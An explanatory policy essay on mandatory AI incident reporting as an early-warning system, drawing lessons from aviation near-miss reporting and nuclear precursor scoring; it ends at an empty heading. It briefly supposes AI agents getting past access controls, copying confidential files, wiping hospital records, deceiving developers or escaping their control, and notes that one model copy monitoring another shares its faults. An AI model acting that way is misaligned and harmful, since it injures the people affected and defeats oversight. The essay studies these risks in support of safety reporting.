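# Mandatory AI incident reporting as an early-warning system

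## What incident reporting is and what it must do to give warning

Incident reporting means telling an authority, or another body that can use the information, that something has gone wrong with a product or operation. A reporting duty is a legal requirement to do so. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have long had such duties, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that place them on developers of artificial intelligence (AI). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, explains that designers of a reporting system must decide four things: which events to report, what to say about them, who must or may report them, and who gets the information. A duty also needs a time limit for reporting.

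Incident reports clearly help investigators establish what happened after an accident and help courts decide who is to blame. It is much less certain that they can also give warning early enough for someone to prevent a catastrophe. That depends on seemingly clerical details, such as what counts as an incident and when the reporting period begins.

### Before the legal duties

Compulsory reporting of AI incidents is new. In July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandates for general-purpose AI (systems such as large language models, which people can put to many different uses), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Voluntary projects had been keeping records for years. The AI Incident Database, modelled on similar databases in aviation and computer security, accepts submissions from anyone, and its numbering had passed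 1,800 by November 2026. Its contents depend partly on where its editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, including one about an arrest in June 2021, and warned that a cluster from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of local news and so did not show how often harm occurs there. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, supplied definitions in 2024 and then a standard form, for which *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selected 29 fields from 88 candidates and made seven of them mandatory. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* scans the news automatically and listed about 18,935 items in November 2026, including a German official's forecast that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs in the country over 15 years. Wei and Heim call the voluntary databases a good first step but say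 that the entries often lack the information needed to learn from an event. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, they add, come from civil society, but the companies hold the logs.

### Incidents, near misses and precursors

Broadly, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or did something that its operators count as a failure. A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could easily have done so. A precursor is an earlier event that shares part of the causal path of a later accident. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) gets past a faulty access control, reaches a server it should not have access to, and does nothing there. That event is a near miss. If another agent gets through the same fault a year later and wipes a hospital's records, the earlier event was also a precursor. People can be sure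 that an event was a precursor only in hindsight, so a law cannot just require companies to report precursors. It has to require reports of a kind of event that is likely to include them. The condition that makes an event reportable under a law is called the law's trigger.

The OECD's official definition of an AI incident and the AI Incident Database's unofficial one treat near misses differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD's definitions paper, requires actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes a near miss as an "AI hazard", along with anything else that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident but defines it narrowly. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton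 and McGregor, 2026), a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, because something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

That rule is reasonable for a catalogue of harms but worse for early warning, because the robot did move abnormally, and the safeguard on the next robot may fail.

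### When it happened, when someone noticed, when someone reported it

An event, its detection and its report happen at three different times, which are easy to confuse. The reporting clock is the time the law allows for a report and the point from which the law counts that time. Suppose an agent copies confidential files on 1 March, an engineer finds the traces on 20 April, and the company files its report on 5 May. Under a 15-day clock that starts at detection, the company is on time, but the authority hears about the event 65 days after it happened. If the clock started at the event, the deadline would have passed before anyone knew there was something to report. The law therefore has to count from when someone learns of the event, which gives more time to companies that look less carefully.

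Detection is a bottleneck. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some standard reporting forms also do not show how long detection took. The European Commission's template has separate fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when it was detected, but the OECD form has only one date field, for the first known occurrence.

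*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which treats incident data much as epidemiologists treat case counts, recommends near-real-time reporting, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign. Basing deadlines on outcomes makes sense for emergency response, but a near miss has a benign outcome by definition, so the events most useful as warnings would get the longest deadline.

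### Accountability and warning

Reporting systems serve two purposes, which Wei and Heim call accountability (holding someone responsible for harm already done) and safety learning (finding out what is going wrong in order to prevent worse). Early warning is part of safety learning. One system could in principle serve both purposes, but Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that this is rare in practice because the two purposes tend to need opposite designs.

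When the aim is accountability, harm is the natural trigger for a report because it is comparatively easy to verify and gives a regulator grounds for a penalty. Requiring reports of harm can also change behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

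A harm trigger comes too late to give warning. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) also point out that a developer may see the dangerous event and never see the harm. If thieves copy a model, the copying may show up in the developer's logs, but whatever the thieves do next happens on other people's computers. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a short list of events that people must escalate whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

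Near misses are also much more common than accidents, so there is more to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm; another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. (These figures come from outside AI, where the ratio may be quite different.)

Requiring companies to report every near miss could overwhelm a reporting system. Overly broad criteria have done this in other fields, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later. This is sensible for getting clean data, but it means that a new system gives the least warning in its first years. Fear of punishment is also a problem, because a company that expects a fine for admitting a near miss has a strong incentive to overlook it. India's AI governance guidelines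 address this by not threatening penalties for reports to a national incident database, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The same survey found no instrument with a binding duty to report near misses.

### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in what they refer to, and a rough idea of how today's systems work makes the differences easier to see. A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called model weights, which are set during training. Computers run the calculation on enormous amounts of text, compare each prediction with the text that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights determine what the model does, so someone who steals the file containing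 them has more or less stolen the model.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a legal limit stated in FLOP. California's is 10<sup>26</sup>. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. Architecture is the basic design of a system, meaning its parts, how it learns and how it produces outputs. It varies even among current models. In a dense model every weight takes part in every output, while in a sparse model only a small subset does. A future design might have no fixed set of weights.

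A trigger can refer to any of the following.

- **Resources.** The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a training cost of $100 million. Strictly speaking, a threshold like this settles which systems the law covers, not which events, but the effect on reporting is the same: an event below the line is not reportable, however alarming it is. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate compute even before training begins, which is convenient, and that policymakers use it as a proxy for capability or risk, which it tracks imperfectly.
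- **Components.** Theft of model weights is the usual example. The trigger is precise, and it is useless for a system that has no such component.
- **Behaviour.** The system deceived its developer, say, or escaped its developer's control. A trigger of this kind can apply before any harm occurs and to any architecture, but someone has to recognise the behaviour, and lawyers can argue for a long time about what counts as deception.
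- **Harm.** Deaths, injuries and financial losses are the easiest to establish and do not depend on how the system works. They are also the latest.

Laws combine these conditions. California's law, for example, covers unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. Such an incident must therefore meet a resource condition (compute), a component condition (weights) and a harm condition (death or injury), and each added condition narrows the set of reportable events.

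### Warning as a chain

For a report to work as a warning, five things have to go right. A precursor occurs; someone detects it; it meets the legal definition; the developer reports it in time; and someone with the power to do something acts on the report. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of an effective warning is

The probability that an incident occurs and that its report leads to action is the product of five probabilities: that the incident occurs, that someone detects it if it occurs, that it meets the reporting definition if detected, that someone reports it in time if it meets the definition, and that someone acts on the report if it is timely.

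Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.08

Most of those factors look reasonably high, yet the system gives an effective warning only about one time in thirteen (0.076). The weak point is the definition, at 0.3. Raising it to 0.9 with the other factors unchanged would increase the result to about 0.23, while perfect punctuality would increase it only to 0.084.

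The numbers are not estimates for AI, but there is some evidence on how individual links fail. On detection, Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI, and they observe that the signs of an incident may be scattered among developers, cloud providers and the firms that build products on a model. On definitions, Wei and Heim cite Kesari on state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies did not report cases in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key, and consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance can be poor even when a duty clearly applies, as with reporting adverse reactions to vaccines. Acting on reports also costs money, and they cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years for the US cybersecurity agency to administer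 and review compulsory cyber-incident reports.

Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They describe three layers (event data, definitions and triggers), each of which depends on the one before, so a gap in one carries through to the next. They then ran ten real and structured incidents through their own escalation framework, which includes a step specifically for near misses. It escalated five, put two in a lower "alert" category and discarded three, including an alleged ricin plot that they themselves label a near miss. Ten cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a framework with a near-miss step can still discard a near miss.

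The simple product leaves out two complications. First, an accident may have several precursors. Repetition helps with detection, since an engineer may notice a later precursor after a monitor missed an earlier one. It does much less to make up for a narrow definition, because a law that excludes a certain kind of event excludes every instance of it. Second, the factors affect one another. A broader definition brings in more reports, and an agency with the same staff will act on a smaller share of them. Suppose that widening the definition raises its factor from 0.3 to 0.9 but halves the chance of action, from 0.5 to 0.25. The product still rises, from about 0.08 to about 0.11. If the chance of action falls below about 0.17, the broader definition gives less warning than the narrow one.

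## Aviation: accident reports and confidential near-miss reports

Airlines have used near-miss reports for longer than most industries, and people who design reporting systems elsewhere often start from the American model. The United States set up its system after a crash in 1974. Six weeks before that crash, another crew had narrowly avoided a similar one.

### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 bound for Washington diverted to Dulles International Airport because of high winds. A controller cleared it for an instrument approach while it was 44 miles out, and gave no altitude restriction. The crew took this as permission to descend directly to 1,800 feet. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one stretch of the approach, discussed it with the crew, and decided they could descend anyway. The aircraft hit a mountainside at about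 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent federal agency that investigates US air accidents. Its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) attributes the crash to the crew's decision to descend, and attributes that decision to unclear procedures that left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for what.

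They also found the earlier flight, in which a crew from another airline had accepted the same approach in October 1974, descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the radio beacon they were flying towards, and landed safely. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The crew realised what they had done only when they looked at the chart again afterwards. They reported it through a programme their airline had recently started, which let pilots report mistakes anonymously and without punishment.

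Besides warning its own pilots, United contacted staff in the Dulles tower who worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control. The usual account leaves this out. The airline came away believing that controllers would start issuing the clearance closer to the airport and would watch flights on radar when they had time. It then showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, so it recommended no changes to the FAA and sent a notice to its own crews. Nobody told the pilots of other airlines, who could have acted on the warning by reading the chart more carefully.

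TWA itself had warned the FAA earlier, writing in July 1970 about clearances without altitudes and describing the situation as potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it six months later. The NTSB listed as a contributing factor the agency's failure to resolve a problem it had known about for years. The warning process had therefore already failed once, at the stage of acting on a report, before the United report failed to reach the people who needed it.

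### From the regulator to NASA

Witnesses told the investigators that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA responded before the investigation had finished. The agency's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), a circular from that May, let anyone send it a written report of a hazard. If the report was sent within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, unless the case involved recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime or an accident.

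Those terms were generous, since one person's report protected everyone else in the cockpit and the tower. But the reports went to the agency that could take away a pilot's licence. The agency promised anonymity only on written request and as far as the law allowed, although its earlier programme for near midair collisions had shown that people's willingness to report depended heavily on anonymity.

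In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA does aviation research and has no power to discipline pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), funded by the FAA, opened on 15 April 1976.

### How a report moves through the system

Anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. They can report an event even if nobody was hurt and no rule was broken. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current version of the circular, invites reports of actual or potential safety deficiencies.

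Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA bars them and their managers from working for the FAA or an airline. The analysts first remove reports of crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. They send both kinds to the FAA with the names attached, and also send crime reports to the Department of Justice and accident reports to the NTSB.

For everything else, NASA removes the names. An analyst can use the identifying strip on each form to telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter without keeping a copy, deletes any other identifying details and destroys the original report. According to the FAA, confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

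The strip serves as a receipt. A federal regulation stops the FAA from using the report itself in an enforcement case, but the agency may still learn of the violation in some other way and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will then impose no fine and no licence suspension, provided that

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and revealed no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
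- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

The ten days start on the date of the violation, or on the date when the person became aware of it or should have become aware of it. A pilot therefore gains no extra time by failing to check for a violation.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. When its analysts spot one, they remove the names from the report and send it to whoever can deal with the problem. Urgent hazards go out as alert bulletins and less urgent ones as "For Your Information" notices. After one notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging and moving a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of unused pavement for part of the active airfield. The analysts also take selected cases to a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. Fuller versions of selected reports go into a public database, and extracts appear in a monthly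 newsletter, which is how the warning would have reached the TWA crew.

The system averaged about 400 reports a month when it was new and now generally receives more than 10,000, with over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). February 2026 was quieter, with 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots and 266 from controllers. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. In the system's first quarter, NASA sent out 130 bulletins from 1,464 reports, about one for every eleven, and received responses to 108 of them, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that NASA now misses more, since many reports presumably describe hazards that are already known, but someone still has to read them all to find the few that matter.

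NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. It can point to changes that drew on them, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight.

### What airlines have to report

Accidents are reported through a separate, compulsory system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standard in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Annex 13 defines an accident, roughly, as an event during a flight in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers major damage, or the aircraft disappears. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate that an accident was highly probable. The country where the event happened notifies the other countries concerned and investigates solely to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign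 blame. *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026) mentions that ICAO recommends a final report within twelve months where possible.

US rules require aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, including flight-control failures, in-flight fires and some collision-avoidance alerts. Congress has made the agency responsible for investigating civil aviation accidents and serious incidents (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

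Mandatory reporting covers some near misses, those where the danger was obvious. Investigators have names, wreckage and flight recorders to work from, and they can count the events because every event above a fixed threshold must be reported. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) covers events below that threshold, which only the person who made the mistake may have noticed. It gives up names, and with them most of the chance to check a report, to learn about events that would otherwise go unreported.

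Neither route guarantees that a warning will work. In two recent accidents the precursors were already on record.

### The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta one evening with a faulty sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The false readings set off a stall warning and repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The crew stopped the movement by switching off the electric trim, the motor that adjusts the tail, and continued to Jakarta. The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew, and the fault recurred. This crew did not switch off the electric trim, and all 189 people on board died.

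The first crew had reported the problem, but their entry in the maintenance log left out the stall warning and their use of the trim cut-out, according to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. The entry mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. Engineers worked on the logged problems and released the aircraft. The committee considered the flight a serious incident that warranted an official investigation.

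The precursor occurred, the pilots detected it, and it met the legal definition. The warning chain broke at the report, which was quick but left out the most important symptoms. A stricter deadline for telling the authorities would hardly have helped, because even a 24-hour deadline would have fallen after the crash. Only the airline's own engineers and the next crew could have acted in time. The pilots also cannot easily be blamed entirely for the incomplete description, because nobody had told them the system existed.

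The crash was itself a precursor to another. Within weeks, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault, but they let the 737 MAX keep flying. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet half a mile from Reagan National Airport, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet had just turned on to its final approach to runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter route along the Potomac River. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent to that runway, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river.

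They then collected what various organisations had on file about close encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport.

| Record | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS public database | 1988 – 2024 | 33 |
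| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: under 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 |

In a written report from April 2024, an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter with no warning from the tower, and suggested better separation along the river. Another pilot, landing on runway 33, reported that a helicopter crew confirmed they had the plane in sight and then appeared to turn into its path. On the night of the collision, the helicopter crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight.

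Yet hardly anyone had identified the danger. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union told the NTSB that they had not found a heightened risk of collision with helicopters there in their data. A national data-sharing programme had identified some risk near two bridges. The Army battalion that routinely flew the routes had no hazard reports about them on file. But in one analysis, 49% of helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

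The reporting definition was part of the problem. The airline required its pilots to report every "resolution advisory", an instruction from the on-board collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. The system suppresses those instructions below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. Pilots could report low-altitude conflicts voluntarily, but mandatory reporting depended on an alarm that was switched off where the two kinds of traffic came closest. The suppressed alarms also made the statistics look reassuring. The airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7, which placed it 114th out of 257 airports.

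The larger failure was in how the FAA used the information available to it. The agency had no standard definition of a close-proximity event and did not routinely combine its radar data to look for such events. Controllers at the airport and other helicopter operators had raised concerns about known conflict areas, but the FAA did not act on their recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It found that the probable cause included the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to an approach path and its failure to review the routes and available data or act on recommendations. The probable cause also included the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The board also listed as causes the helicopter crew's failure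 to keep clear, the tower team's workload and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter error. When the board met to adopt the report, its chair spoke of whole organisations failing to act on "readily available data" (Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision*).

It is fair to allow for hindsight. The 15,214 encounters were only 1.6% of commercial operations at the airport in that period, and the radar counts do not distinguish real scares from cases where the helicopter pilot was deliberately keeping clear by eye. Still, the FAA could have done years earlier what it did after the accident, when it restricted the airspace immediately and removed that section of Route 4 from its charts within seven weeks.

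### Why nobody can read a rate off voluntary reports

The number of reports that arrive is roughly

reports = flights × hazardous events per flight × share of events that someone reports

and a voluntary system observes only the left-hand side. Suppose there are a million flights, one hazardous event per thousand flights, and a 10% chance that anybody reports it. That gives 100 reports. If the hazard then halves while the reporting share triples, the count rises to 150, and flying looks more dangerous when it has become safer.

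This makes both rises and falls in real figures hard to interpret. ASRS intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and was back at 106,087 in 2023. NASA called that year's surge a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, and it may well have been. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) filed 210 reports in a similar voluntary programme in January 2025 and 146 in June. The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists the season, better training and safer flying as possible reasons, and adds that people may have been reporting less.

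The reporting share also varies by type of event. The ten-day waiver gives pilots a strong reason to report a mistake that a controller probably saw, and a weaker one to report a mistake that nobody else could know about. Analysts also choose which reports enter the ASRS database in full, so the 33 encounters found there are not a complete count of those reported. Measuring a rate requires a source that does not depend on anyone's decision to report, such as radar. A single voluntary report can still establish that a hazard exists and, unlike radar, show how it looked from the cockpit.

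### What aviation had that AI developers lack

Thousands of crews fly the same approaches in a fairly small number of aircraft types, so when the United crew misread the chart, their experience applied almost exactly to the TWA crew six weeks later. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and customers use each model for tasks that its developer may never have considered. AI incident reports do have one advantage, because all copies of a model share the same weights and so, unlike pilots, have the same faults. But a fault may appear only under an unusual combination of instructions and tools, and a report is of limited use to people who cannot tell whether their own circumstances are similar.

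Aviation also has standard terms for the events people report. The FAA defines a near midair collision as one in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed, and ASRS analysts use common categories to code the reports they examine in full. Gaps remain after fifty years, such as the missing definition of a close-proximity event at Washington. The gaps in AI are much wider. The OECD and the AI Incident Database disagree about whether a near miss is an incident.

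The NTSB is independent of the airlines and the FAA, and in the Washington case it listed the FAA's own decisions first in the probable cause. Recorders also let it establish facts that no survivor could have reported. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but Homendy explains that someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the words "pass behind that". When an AI system fails, the developer usually holds the logs and investigates itself.

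Lastly, pilots have personal reasons to report. They are on board, and the waiver matters to them because the FAA can suspend their licences. They can also write to NASA without asking their employer. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to protect, so the same offer would not benefit them. The company faces the penalties and decides whether to report, so safe-harbour proposals for AI (protection from some penalties or liability in return for prompt reporting) have to persuade the company's lawyers as well as the person who saw what happened.

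## Nuclear power: measuring how close a near miss came

NASA's analysts use their judgement to pick out the few aviation reports that matter most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, goes further by estimating the probability that a serious event at a nuclear plant would have ended in damage to the reactor core. It began doing this in 1979, after an accident at one plant that closely resembled a near miss at another eighteen months earlier.

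### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactors at both plants. In this type of reactor, water carries heat away from the core, and a tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure high enough to stop the water boiling. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure rises too far and should close when it drops.

In September 1977 the relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio stuck open. Water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressuriser rose because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into it. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps replacing the lost water. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% power and that after about 20 minutes they closed a second valve, which stopped the leak.

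On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The emergency pumps started automatically. The operators worried that the pressuriser was filling up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. The official inquiry's report, *The Need For Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion even if the reactor could run again, and found that the main health effect was mental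 stress.

Several people had foreseen this. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out the likelihood of the same operator error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and both the manufacturer and the NRC received his analysis. The President's Commission found that none of this led to a notice to the companies that ran the plants.

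Before the TWA crash, the warning stayed mostly inside one airline. In the nuclear case, it reached the manufacturer and the regulator, and both investigated. Of the five links in the warning chain, only action failed, so a broader reporting definition or a shorter deadline would have made no difference. The commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but nobody resolved them.

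The NRC also had a reason to take the event seriously but did not use it. Its licensing reviews concentrated on sudden breaks in very large pipes, but the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor accident, had found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The commission concluded from the study that the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island by 1979, since US plants had operated for more than 400 reactor-years.

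### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission's staff asked, "What if one more thing had gone wrong?" NRC staff now ask much the same question about less serious events through the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. An expert review group recommended the programme in September 1978. The NRC set it up the following summer and published the programme's first major report in June 1982, covering events from 1969 to 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

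Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, whose staff screen every report. For events that might be precursors, analysts take a probabilistic model of the plant, mark as failed whatever failed in the event, and assign the remaining equipment and human actions their estimated probabilities of failure. They then use the model to calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two versions of this calculation.

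After an event that demanded a response, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of grid power, the analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*. This is the probability of core damage given that event and any failures that came with it.

If a safeguard was broken but wasn't needed during that time, analysts calculate the *increase in core damage probability* over the period it was out of order. Suppose a broken pump raises the probability of core damage from 20 to 40 in a million per year, and the fault lasts 90 days. The increase is 20 in a million × 90/365, or about 5 in a million. The score gets worse the longer a fault stays hidden. If the staff had found this one within 18 days, the increase would have been below 1 in a million.

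The basic threshold for a precursor is 1 in a million. An "important" precursor reaches 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one 1 in 1,000. In the 1990s the agency had a formal goal of at most one significant precursor a year, according to NRC staff (1999). From 1969 to 2005 the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions, of which only 262 exceeded 1 in a million and 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

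The programme has identified fewer precursors in recent years. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists six, and the 2020 report lists seven (Thaggard, 2021, *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report*). In 2024 the programme identified ten. Operators filed 165 event reports that year. Screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the remaining 24. The tenth came from an inspection, for a condition that had no event report, so even a mature reporting requirement needs inspections alongside it.

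The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) also illustrates why a score is more useful than a count. Of the 74 precursors the programme identified between 2015 and 2024, two, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would give those two less than 3% of the weight.

One of the 2024 precursors occurred at the South Texas Project, where Unit 1 lost its connection to the grid on 24 July. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. The analysts estimated the conditional core damage probability at 4 in a million.

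A transformer fire at the Waterford plant that March scored higher, at 6 in a million, but does not count as a precursor. For events that demand a response, the NRC sets the threshold at 1 in a million or a plant-specific value, whichever is higher, and Waterford's is 18 in a million. This is meant to keep routine shutdowns off the list, but it also means that some events are left off while lower-scoring ones are included. The process is also slow. Waterford sent its report 56 days after the fire, and the NRC took another 48 days to finish screening it. That is fast enough to find weaknesses across an industry, but not to warn another plant that is about to have the same problem.

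### A small event tree

The models combine two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something that has gone wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Analysts often use fault trees to find the probabilities on an event tree's branches.

Suppose a valve sticks open and two safeguards remain, either of which is enough to protect the core. Using invented numbers, say the first fails with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.02.

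| First safeguard | Second safeguard | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.9 | Core safe |
| Fails | Works | 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098 | Core safe |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 | Core damage |

The conditional probability of core damage is 0.002, or 1 in 500, which would make the event a significant precursor. Nothing bad happened on the day, but that does not affect the calculation.

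But multiplying 0.1 by 0.02 is only correct if the failure of the first safeguard tells us nothing about the second. Suppose instead that both need the same electrical supply, which fails with probability 0.01 and disables both. Keep the overall failure rates at 0.1 and 0.02, so that tests of each safeguard on its own would give the same results as before. The probability that both fail is now

0.01 + (0.09 × 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 0.011

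The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that both safeguards fail for separate reasons. The result is more than five times the original answer. In the worst case, the first safeguard fails every time the second does, and the probability that both fail is 0.02, or ten times the original.

Three Mile Island had a dependence of this kind. The stuck valve both drained the reactor and produced the misleading water level reading that led operators to turn down the emergency cooling pumps. A tree that treated the stuck valve and the operators' action as independent would have made the accident look far less likely than it was. Maintenance can also remove a backup at the wrong moment. At Watts Bar in May 2024, an operator closed the wrong valve on one of two cooling systems while the other was out of service for planned work, so neither was available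 for four minutes. NRC analysts look for such overlaps when they score an event, although this one was too brief to count as a precursor.

AI developers should expect the same problem if they use one copy of a model to monitor another. Copies have the same faults, so multiplying their error rates would underestimate the chance that both fail.

### What the score depends on

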